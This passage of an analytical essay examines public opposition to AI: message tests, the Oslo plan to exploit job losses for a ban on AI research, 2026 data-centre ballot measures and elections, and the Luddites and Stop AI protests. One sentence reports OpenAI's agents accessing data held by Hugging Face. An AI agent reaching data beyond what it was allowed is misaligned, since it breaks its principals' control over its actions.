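| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Messages about jobs did worse here than in the American test, but that test had no environmental messages, and the two studies also differed in country and method. Their results on extinction were similar. The LessWrong post describes the same pattern outside surveys, citing the roughly 300 people who attended PauseAI's largest protest and the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because attending a protest takes much more time than signing a petition.

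Other tests suggest that campaigners can still talk about catastrophe if they raise other concerns first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August. Participants used dials to show their reactions as they heard a script that began with jobs, data centres and children, then covered catastrophic risks, and ended with regulation.

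In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents accessing data held by Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified and began to find catastrophe plausible. Engagious also added an acknowledgment that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Engagious gives no scores, and different people may have attended each round.

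Blaming someone specific also seems to make messages more effective. *UK Compass* reports a British test of five policy messages, which people rated from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100. The best messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that held nobody accountable did well at first but did poorly once people thought about them.

Campaigners sometimes choose different speakers, as well as different words, for different audiences. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, an American non-profit, spent a six-figure sum on two advertisements, described in The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The one on Fox News and Newsmax showed the Republican senator Ted Cruz asking Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk replied, "Likely 20 percent." Trump's former strategist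 Steve Bannon then warned that higher productivity meant eliminating tech workers. The one on MSNBC and CNN showed the columnist Ezra Klein predicting unprecedented disruption to the labour market, then Sanders warning that today's jobs would disappear.

Both advertisements warned about jobs, and they did not contradict each other. A Fox viewer who saw the MSNBC version might dislike Sanders but would have no reason to feel deceived.

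Some advice on wording rests on weaker evidence. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* describes a tool that tests messages on 17 simulated audiences, and recommends saying "standards" instead of "regulation". It warns that one word can reduce support by 9 to 20 points, but that figure comes from research on climate messages and may not apply to AI.

### Using public anger for other ends

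If extinction doesn't move people but electricity bills do, someone who fears extinction may be tempted to make use of the anger about bills. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, another LessWrong post, lists three ways in which this might slow unsafe AI:

1. **Permission.** Public dislike of AI makes it easier for people with influence to use it. Journalists attacked American monopolies in the early 1900s knowing that resentful readers would buy their papers, and this helped President Theodore Roosevelt to break up the monopolies. A whistleblower at an AI company might similarly speak up if the public seemed likely to listen.
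2. **Lip service.** Companies promise what the public wants, and activists, investors and regulators can then use the promise against them. The post concedes that oil companies' green advertising was often hypocritical, but argues that the alternative was no change at all.
3. **Friction.** Public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. Even a failed bill warns companies that another may follow, which might lead them to spend more on safety.

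Friction has the best evidence behind it, since campaigners have delayed data centres. But delaying a data centre doesn't make developers train models more carefully. The post suggests that everyday worries could prepare people to care about extinction, but says that arguing for this is beyond its scope. If they don't, the anger may slow AI down without making it safer.

The writer also admits that anger can backfire, for example by encouraging companies to put on a show of safety. One commenter on the post says that ill-informed attacks on AI art have driven annoyed people to support faster development. The writer replies that the online forum where these people gather has only about 13,000 members. The commenter's more serious objection is that many people who are hostile to AI think companies invented the idea of superintelligence to sell products, so they are unlikely to campaign for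 a treaty to prevent it.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo propose a more drastic plan, which is to use unrest over job losses to win a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one might come too late to help, and there might be no warning accident at all.

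They argue that mass unemployment is harder to explain away and that unions can organise across borders. But the job losses would have to come quickly, because if they were gradual, politicians could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so campaigners might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

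Sterri and Skjelbred accept that the plan is "ethically dubious". They also say it could increase the danger, since jobless experts might misuse AI and angry voters might turn to authoritarians. They defend the plan partly by arguing that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

This defence fits the plan badly because the ban would cut off many of the later benefits that are supposed to justify the harm. Compensation can also make it rational for workers to accept AI, and the plan would withhold it because it might persuade them. The workers would suffer for a campaign whose main purpose they had not chosen.

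Even without such a plan, anger is hard to steer because people attach it to agendas they already had, as Sun argues in *AI populism's warning shots*. A union that wins job guarantees may see no reason to keep campaigning against superintelligence. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves note that a labour-led ban might also stigmatise or outlaw AI safety research, because workers could fear it would lead to more capable systems.

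*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that the public make AI impossible for politicians to ignore while experts draft the laws. It identifies two main dangers, that people will demand the wrong thing and that AI will become one party's cause, as climate change did in the United States. Its hopeful example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew far beyond the campaign that followed the death of teenager Molly Russell. The post describes the link from nearby harms to controls on the most powerful AI as its least proven claim.

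### Andrew Ng's charge

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, accuses some organisations of surveying the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He makes the accusation in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a March 2026 letter in which he also says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction. He cites a British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, in which messages about extinction failed while messages about warfare and the environment did better.

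Campaign groups look for messages that work. Social Change Lab's funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, asked for $52,750 to find framings that turn concern into action, and offered to advise at least two advocacy organisations. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had complained about this practice earlier. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, campaigners had found that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

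Ng's word "whatever" goes further by suggesting that campaigners don't care whether a message is true. Testing messages doesn't show that. A hospital may test which leaflet persuades more people to get vaccinated, and the leaflet can still be accurate. Social Change Lab also publicly announced its aims and promised to publish its results.

Ng's criticism is stronger when a campaign's remedy has little to do with the harm it uses to get attention. The Engagious script opens with jobs, but none of its six policies protects jobs:

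- government testing of AI systems for risks
- reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- tighter export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

This list offers something to a resident worried about a data centre but almost nothing to a cashier worried about her job. Still, participants in the first round supported the policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the campaign may not need to mislead anyone to win their support.

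Ng proposes judging whether a group is consistent or just promotes whatever concern will sway the public at the time. The same standard applies to supporters of AI, who also test their messages. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, reports that only one of its pro-AI arguments measurably changed British opinion, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. Engagious also tested a pro-AI script, and participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. But Engagious treated that script as its opponents' message, so it may have failed partly because its arguments were weak, and Teneo's result shows that a better argument can work.

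Ng also says that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power and that this led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. The comparison is a good reason to check who benefits from a frightening message. It applies most directly to his claim that large AI companies exaggerate dangers to block free rivals, and hardly at all to residents complaining about their own water.

### How the industry and the government reply

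Hillman and Couldry argue that the trillions of dollars going into AI give investors a reason to present its expansion as inevitable. If nothing can stop AI, there is little point in campaigning against it. The British government makes a milder version of this claim when it promises to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker", which assumes that AI will arrive and leaves open only who will profit. But companies' heavy spending on elections suggests that regulation can make a difference.

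Advocates of light regulation cite competition with China as a reason to reject the opponents' remedies even if their complaints are fair. "We cannot lose that race," Ted Cruz says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. He argues that light regulation of the internet helped the American economy grow from about the size of the European Union's in 1993 to more than 50% larger. But he names shale oil and gas as the other main cause, so the comparison can't show how much regulation mattered. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says in The Daily Wire's *See the Woke AI Father's Day Scenario* that winning the race also means clearing hurdles put up by state legislatures and "woke politicians".

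The argument about China is a serious objection to a pause that binds only the United States. It is much weaker against a rule on companion chatbots for children, which would hardly help China build better models. Opponents of AI can also use it to argue for an international agreement. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of them wanted a binding agreement between countries, which is close to what PauseAI wants.

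Another reply is that organised groups invented the opposition and spread it. The heads of Leading the Future, the industry's election committee, promised to expose "misinformation being spread by ideological groups", according to Enterprise Security Tech. Some claims do deserve to be called misinformation, including the thousandfold water figure from Chile. But organised campaigns don't explain public concern well, because Pew recorded the big jump in concern in 2023, before campaigners had done most of this message testing.

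The harshest reply targets the critics themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI was "a form of murder", because of the lives AI might save. Some internal US intelligence bulletins warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" and list "environmental extremists" as a possible danger to data centres. Hillman and Couldry, who report on the bulletins, compare the label to "anti-communism" in the Cold War, which also discredited people who were not communists.

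Police have good reason to watch for violence, since there have been attacks, and the first of those phrases is explicitly about violence. The danger is that officials could stretch it to cover peaceful opponents. Putting a mother who speaks at a planning meeting in the same category as an arsonist would give them an excuse to ignore her question about water.

### Whether each side would state its frame openly

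Immanuel Kant argued that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. Similarly, a useful test of a frame is whether the people behind it would explain it to the audience they are trying to persuade.

Local groups and unions could easily be open about their aims, because they mostly want what they ask for. Sanders already argues in public for taxing billionaires, and the Alliance for a Better Future openly wants to keep state laws. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announces that the institute may spend up to $8 million on its "Protect What's Human" campaign.

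Campaigners who fear extinction but talk about children could also say so openly. They could tell parents, "We worry about your children's chatbots, and even more about what comes next." Trippenbach and colleagues come close to saying this. The case is less clear for groups that coach online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning their followers about rogue AI. Followers can judge such a video fairly if the creator mentions the coaching.

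The Oslo plan does worst. It would need some people to speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt. Sterri and Skjelbred write that public knowledge of the strategy would undermine it, and leave open whether anyone could keep it secret. They published it in an academic journal, which was honest but makes secrecy harder.

The AI industry is open about its interest in regulation in some campaigns but not in others. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that set out to advertise for federal rather than state regulation. American Mission, part of the same network, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned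 AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The US government circulates its warnings about anti-technology extremists in internal bulletins, so the people they describe may never get a chance to respond, whereas it makes its case about China in public, where anyone can dispute it.

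## How opposition becomes policy: data centres and the 2026 US elections

American opponents of AI have changed policy most where companies need permission to build. A developer usually needs a local government to approve a data centre's site, and often to change the zoning rules on how the land may be used. Residents can fight those decisions at a hearing, in court or at the ballot box, but they get no vote on whether a company may release a new model.

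### How one town stopped a rezoning

Wilmington, a small city in Ohio, rezoned four parcels of land from rural residential to light industrial for a developer's proposed $6 billion data centre. Residents could force a public vote on the change by collecting signatures equal to 35% of the ballots cast in the last election for governor. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a list kept by a non-profit that tracks American elections, gives the threshold as 1,122, which implies that only about 3,200 people had voted. On 20 March 2026, a group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development submitted 1,529 signatures, enough to qualify even if officials rejected a quarter of them.

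In November Wilmington's voters rejected all four rezonings. They denied this developer the rezoning it needed but did not ban data centres from the rest of the city.

A referendum is easier for objectors than a lawsuit. The residents who sued over Google's permit in Chile had to persuade judges that officials had assessed the project badly. The objectors in Wilmington only needed more votes than the other side, and they were guaranteed an answer whether or not their reasons were good.

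Sometimes a developer gives up before the vote. In Monterey Park, California, the investment firm HMC StratCap withdrew its data centre proposal in March and said it would stay out of the ballot campaign, according to Governing. Residents pursued the ballot measure anyway, because a ban passed by voters would bind future city councils. Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban* reports that more than 86% of voters supported the ban in an unofficial count, and that it is believed to be the first permanent one that American voters have approved.

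Courts can still undo a referendum result. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a judge who let a referendum go ahead but warned that its outcome might be invalid if it passed.

In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed five local votes on data centres planned for the year. By the end of election day on 3 November, there had been 47. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that more than 500 local governments had already approved bans or moratoria before that day.

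### What people think of data centres

About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the United States, and even more oppose them in their own communities, according to the October poll reported by ABC News. Gallup found in May that seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their local area. In a December 2025 Blue Rose Research poll cited by Arria, Americans said they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than a data centre.

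In the ABC News poll, many opponents of data centres opposed new ones in the country as a whole. That doesn't fit well with the common dismissal of this opposition as "not in my back yard", meaning that residents accept a thing in general but want it somewhere else. Some respondents may have pictured their own town when they answered the national question, though.

Opposition also crosses party lines. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), University of Massachusetts researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities. Majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%) were opposed. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned damage to the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise. People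 could raise the same objections to a data centre that isn't used for AI, such as one that stores only bank records.

### Candidates change their positions

Less than a year before the election, state leaders of both parties were competing to attract data centres with tax breaks and promises of new infrastructure. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida reversing course over the summer as polls showed the public turning against data centres.

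Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had actively recruited data centres but was one of those who changed position. In August he told regulators to make sure that data centres weren't raising Texans' electricity bills, and to hold up projects until that work was finished. He also promised to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. Levy (2026), in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*, reports that his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, was by then running a television advertisement in rural areas that accused him of "selling you out" to data centre companies. Hinojosa wanted a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. She won, but both candidates had promised tighter rules.

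Georgia's new governor will be Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who called for a statewide pause on data centre construction. Georgians also elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity companies and sets their rates. Democrats took two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centres on bills was a major issue. They won a third seat in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The commission races are better evidence of what voters think about bills than the governor's race, because voters choosing a governor are also weighing schools, crime and abortion.

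Democrats also won the governorship of Ohio, but the state's Senate race shows more clearly how candidates used the issue. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Husted had sponsored a bill meant to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it did not pass. Brown won the race. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

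Pressure came from Republicans as well. In Pennsylvania, the Republican opponent of the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, attacked him over data centres. Shapiro announced that projects would lose fast-track permits and a tax exemption unless developers paid the full cost of their electricity, limited their water use and consulted residents. David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent pushed him into supporting one.

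ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's count of the 34 governor's races with a declared winner. Of those winners, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 support a ban or moratorium. The 32 could include governors who only want data centres to pay their own electricity costs.

### What the new laws and ballot measures do

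On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium on certain state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, while regulators write new standards. Smaller data centres can go ahead, and the order doesn't shut existing ones. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

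Supporters of limits on data centres won 40 of 41 contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 proposals favourable to data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), though many reports said they had passed 40 restrictions.

| What voters did | Contests |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
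| Applied zoning rules to areas that had none | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a rezoning (all in Wilmington) | 4 |
| Rejected another step towards a data centre | 2 |

Nine of the 40 results were advisory, and four came from the same dispute in Wilmington. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 contests, so the results are better evidence of opposition in Ohio than across the country.

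The binding measures vary widely. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Grove City, near Columbus, will require a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. That rule would also apply to a very large warehouse. Supporters of limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require extra review of certain developments.

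Margins were often wide, and Ruddock reports that several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. But the result of 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to how other towns would vote, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already organised. In October 2025 the supervisors of Powhatan County, Virginia, unanimously approved a $3 billion data centre because they wanted the tax revenue.

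### The record of industry money

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from both sides. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million.

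The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

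In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive seat. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

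This record is hard to judge by counting wins, because a group can raise its win rate by backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its overall success rate was 91%, but that figure is little help in judging whether the money changed anything.

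Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. With so little money in those races, the results can't show whether AI money repels or attracts voters.

### Whether data centres decided the elections

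Democrats won both houses of Congress and took governorships in at least five states, and some commentators credit data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. But in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues.

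Both can be true, because a voter can call five different issues "top" but can name only one as the most important.

The group Climate Power published an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). This advantage does not measure how many votes Democrats gained from the issue, because many of the people who preferred them on data centres would have voted for them anyway.

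Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports on a Humans First analysis of Republican counties where developers had proposed data centres. Those counties moved towards Democrats, but so did much of the country. To link the swing to data centres, the analysis would need to show that these counties moved further than similar ones without a project.

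Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the most specific claim, that AI boosters were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Newsweek didn't report how many of the Republicans who won similar seats were also boosters. Suppose 60 House Republicans were defending competitive seats, and 15 lost and 45 won. The figure of 13 boosters among the 15 losers is real, but the other numbers are invented.

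| Boosters among the 45 winners | Share of boosters who lost | Share of other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 39 (87%) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 43 (96%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

In the top row, boosters were more than three times as likely to lose as their colleagues. In the middle row the two groups were equally likely to lose, and in the bottom row boosters were less likely to lose. Newsweek's figure is the same in all three rows.

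Newsweek reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres, which it labels "lean booster", while Democrats averaged 1.97. Favouring data centres was therefore ordinary for a Republican, and many of the winners probably favoured them too. But the average doesn't show the exact share, and it includes members with safe seats, so it doesn't settle which row is closest to the truth.

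Even the top row would be weak evidence. If being a booster had no effect, two or fewer of the 15 losers would still be non-boosters about 5% of the time by chance. Boosters might also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as representing suburbs where the president had become unpopular.

Newsweek's Senate figures are inconsistent. It says that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40%. It seems to have reached 60% by adding Graham, whom it mentions for receiving AI money, not for her score. One of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for the Senate, not a defeated senator. That leaves Husted as the only sitting senator Newsweek names as having lost with a booster score.

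Results for candidates backed by the super PACs suggest that party mattered more than AI. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters had been punishing enthusiasm for AI, the Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than those supported by the other network.

There were also many other reasons for a Democratic victory. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party, though he thinks few people predicted its scale. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that concern about data centres probably didn't flip many votes. The University of Massachusetts researchers say only that Republicans' links with the industry "may have contributed" to their losses,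 a more careful claim than their article's headline.

Nobody has shown that data centres decided the elections, though they could have tipped a close race somewhere. Their effect on policy is much easier to see. Abbott, Shapiro and Crowley all changed their positions before voting began, and two of the three went on to govern or will do so in January.

### Whether moratoria only move construction elsewhere

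Supporters of data centres say a local ban just sends the project, and its tax revenue, to another town. In Arizona, for example, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project after local authorities blocked the rezoning, then announced a revised version near the airport in Buckeye, with the mayor's support. The roughly 500 local governments with bans or moratoria are also a tiny share of the nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States.

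Whether moving a data centre project elsewhere satisfies its opponents depends on what they want. It is enough for residents who fear for their own water supply, but it may not affect their electricity bills, and people who want to slow AI gain only a delay.

Bans also become harder to avoid as they spread. Suppose a developer applies to one town at a time and each town has the same chance of refusing. If one in ten refuses, the developer needs about 1.1 applications on average to get a permit. If half refuse, it needs two, and if four in five refuse, it needs five. If each application takes a year, the average wait rises from just over a year to five years. Real developers apply in several places at once and avoid hostile towns, so the delay would be shorter. But data centres also need a strong grid connection, which rules out most of those 39,000 places.

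Defenders of the campaigns reply, as Sun does, that people with little power use whatever leverage they have. It has produced some results. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centres and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, said developers had to keep trying to earn trust, but warned that moratoria would have "real world consequences" such as lost tax revenue.

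All of these concessions concern buildings. Shapiro's conditions cover electricity, water and consultation, and Abbott's cover bills and taxes. None of them would help an illustrator whose work a company copied or a cashier who expects a machine to replace her. A council would probably struggle to use a permit to help either of them, because courts expect zoning decisions to be about land use. The reply about leverage is therefore convincing when people object to the site itself, but much less so when they are using it to protest about something else.

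So far the opposition has limited where and on what terms companies build data centres, but has done little to limit how people use AI. None of the 41 contests concerned what a chatbot may say, which jobs an employer may automate or what data a company may train on. The share of Americans who use chatbots kept rising while the bans multiplied. Someone in Wilmington who voted against all four rezonings can still use ChatGPT, which runs on servers elsewhere. A long enough shortage of data centres could, however, make AI more expensive or slow its development.

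## When opposition breaks the law, from the Luddites to 2026

Most opponents of AI obey the law, as Wilmington's voters did. A few have blocked doors, damaged buildings or attacked people's homes. Both critics and sympathisers compare them with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. "Luddite" is usually an insult, but Williams thinks the original Luddites deserve a better reputation because they understood that their skilled and relatively high-status way of life was under threat.

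### Who the Luddites were

The Luddites signed their threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The movement began in and around Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-powered frames. They accepted the frame itself, which was more than 200 years old, but objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut-up cloth, hired people without an apprenticeship, or paid less than the customary rate. They broke about 1,000 frames in the first year and often spared those of employers who kept to the customs of the trade.

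In Yorkshire the Luddites were mostly croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. They attacked gig mills and shearing frames, machines that did this work with far fewer people. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked factories that used power looms.

These workers had already tried lawful remedies. The croppers petitioned Parliament for years to enforce old laws, including a Tudor ban on gig mills, but Parliament suspended the laws and then repealed them in 1809. Weavers asked for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808. In 1812 the knitters got a bill to regulate their trade through the Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it. Unions were illegal, and hardly any of these workers could vote.

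Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent as many as 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. That April, Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities in York hanged 17 men the following January, three of them for the murder.

Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay after the first attacks, but the gains did not last. The croppers lost their trade. According to 1817 figures given by the historian E. P. Thompson, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers were out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work. Hand-loom weavers' earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and 1820. Power looms can't explain most of that fall, because in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 of them and some 200,000 hand-loom weavers. War had disrupted exports, and too many people had entered a trade that was easy to learn.

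### Bargaining by riot

In his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and could not legally form a union, so strikes were hard to organise and employers could easily replace strikers. Breaking the knitting frames stopped production even if replacements were willing to work. On this reading, the knitters broke frames to put pressure on their employers, and many had nothing against machinery.

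Other historians are less favourable. Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), judged that the movement achieved little. The economic historian Joel Mokyr treats resistance to machinery largely as an established group defending its interests at the expense of everyone who would gain from cheaper goods. Cheaper cloth eventually benefited millions of people, but most of the croppers did not live to share much of the gain.

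Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted to get rid of the machines themselves. It also barely covers the people whom the Luddites threatened. Horsfall's murder was not a form of bargaining, and an employer who received a letter threatening to burn down his house had reason to fear for his family, whatever the writer's wage demands.

### Technologies that replace workers and technologies that enable them

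The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that people's attitudes to a technology depend on how it affects their incomes. He expects workers to resist replacing technologies, which do work that people already do, much more than enabling technologies, which let people do something new. The power loom was a replacing technology. *AI populism's warning shots* quotes his example of an enabling one, the telescope, which let astronomers see Jupiter's moons and put few people out of work.

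He also argues that governments decide whether the resistance succeeds. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused a patent for the stocking frame because she feared it would make her subjects beggars. By 1811 manufacturers had more influence, and British governments worried about losing trade to foreign rivals, so they supported mechanization.

Later riots support his prediction about workers. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that during the unrest among English farm labourers in the early 1830s, parishes with threshing machines were about twice as likely to have riots as those without. Threshing by hand had given labourers work in winter, when other work was scarce.

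AI is hard to place in Frey's scheme, because the same chatbot can replace some workers and help others. Still, his theory fits the workers who said in a survey that they had undermined their employer's AI because they feared for their jobs. It fits the best-documented crimes against AI companies much less well, because the people involved wrote and spoke mainly about human extinction.

### The blockades of OpenAI

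Stop AI, a group that wants to ban artificial general intelligence, started blocking access to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024. Its notice for a planned trial lists two blockades of an entrance and one of a road in September and October of that year. Its interim leader described the group to the radio station KALW (2025) as nonviolent.

On 22 February 2025, protesters chained OpenAI's front door shut and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

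One of them, 68-year-old former college professor Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer had also subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences.

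In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business, which her lawyer attributed to free-speech concerns. Her sentence was 14 days in jail (of which she would serve seven), fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices.

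The computer scientist Stuart Russell, known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, had testified for her. The verdict is little evidence of whether the jurors believed him, because under California law a defendant who pleads necessity generally has to show that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative, and a judge can stop a jury from considering the defence at all.

Protesters seldom meet that standard. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes an activist who entered chicken and duck farms to expose conditions there. In April 2026 the appeal court rejected his necessity argument but reversed two counts because of a faulty jury instruction.

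### Damage to property and shots at a councillor's home

The damage in Montréal and Amsterdam was more serious than a blocked door. Luccioni and LaCroix call both the graffiti at Mila and the acid thrown at the Amsterdam building site property damage, and note that the media sometimes describe such acts as "physical violence". Of the two, only the acid could have injured someone, such as a builder or a security guard.

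Mila was also a strange target. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could become uncontrollable.

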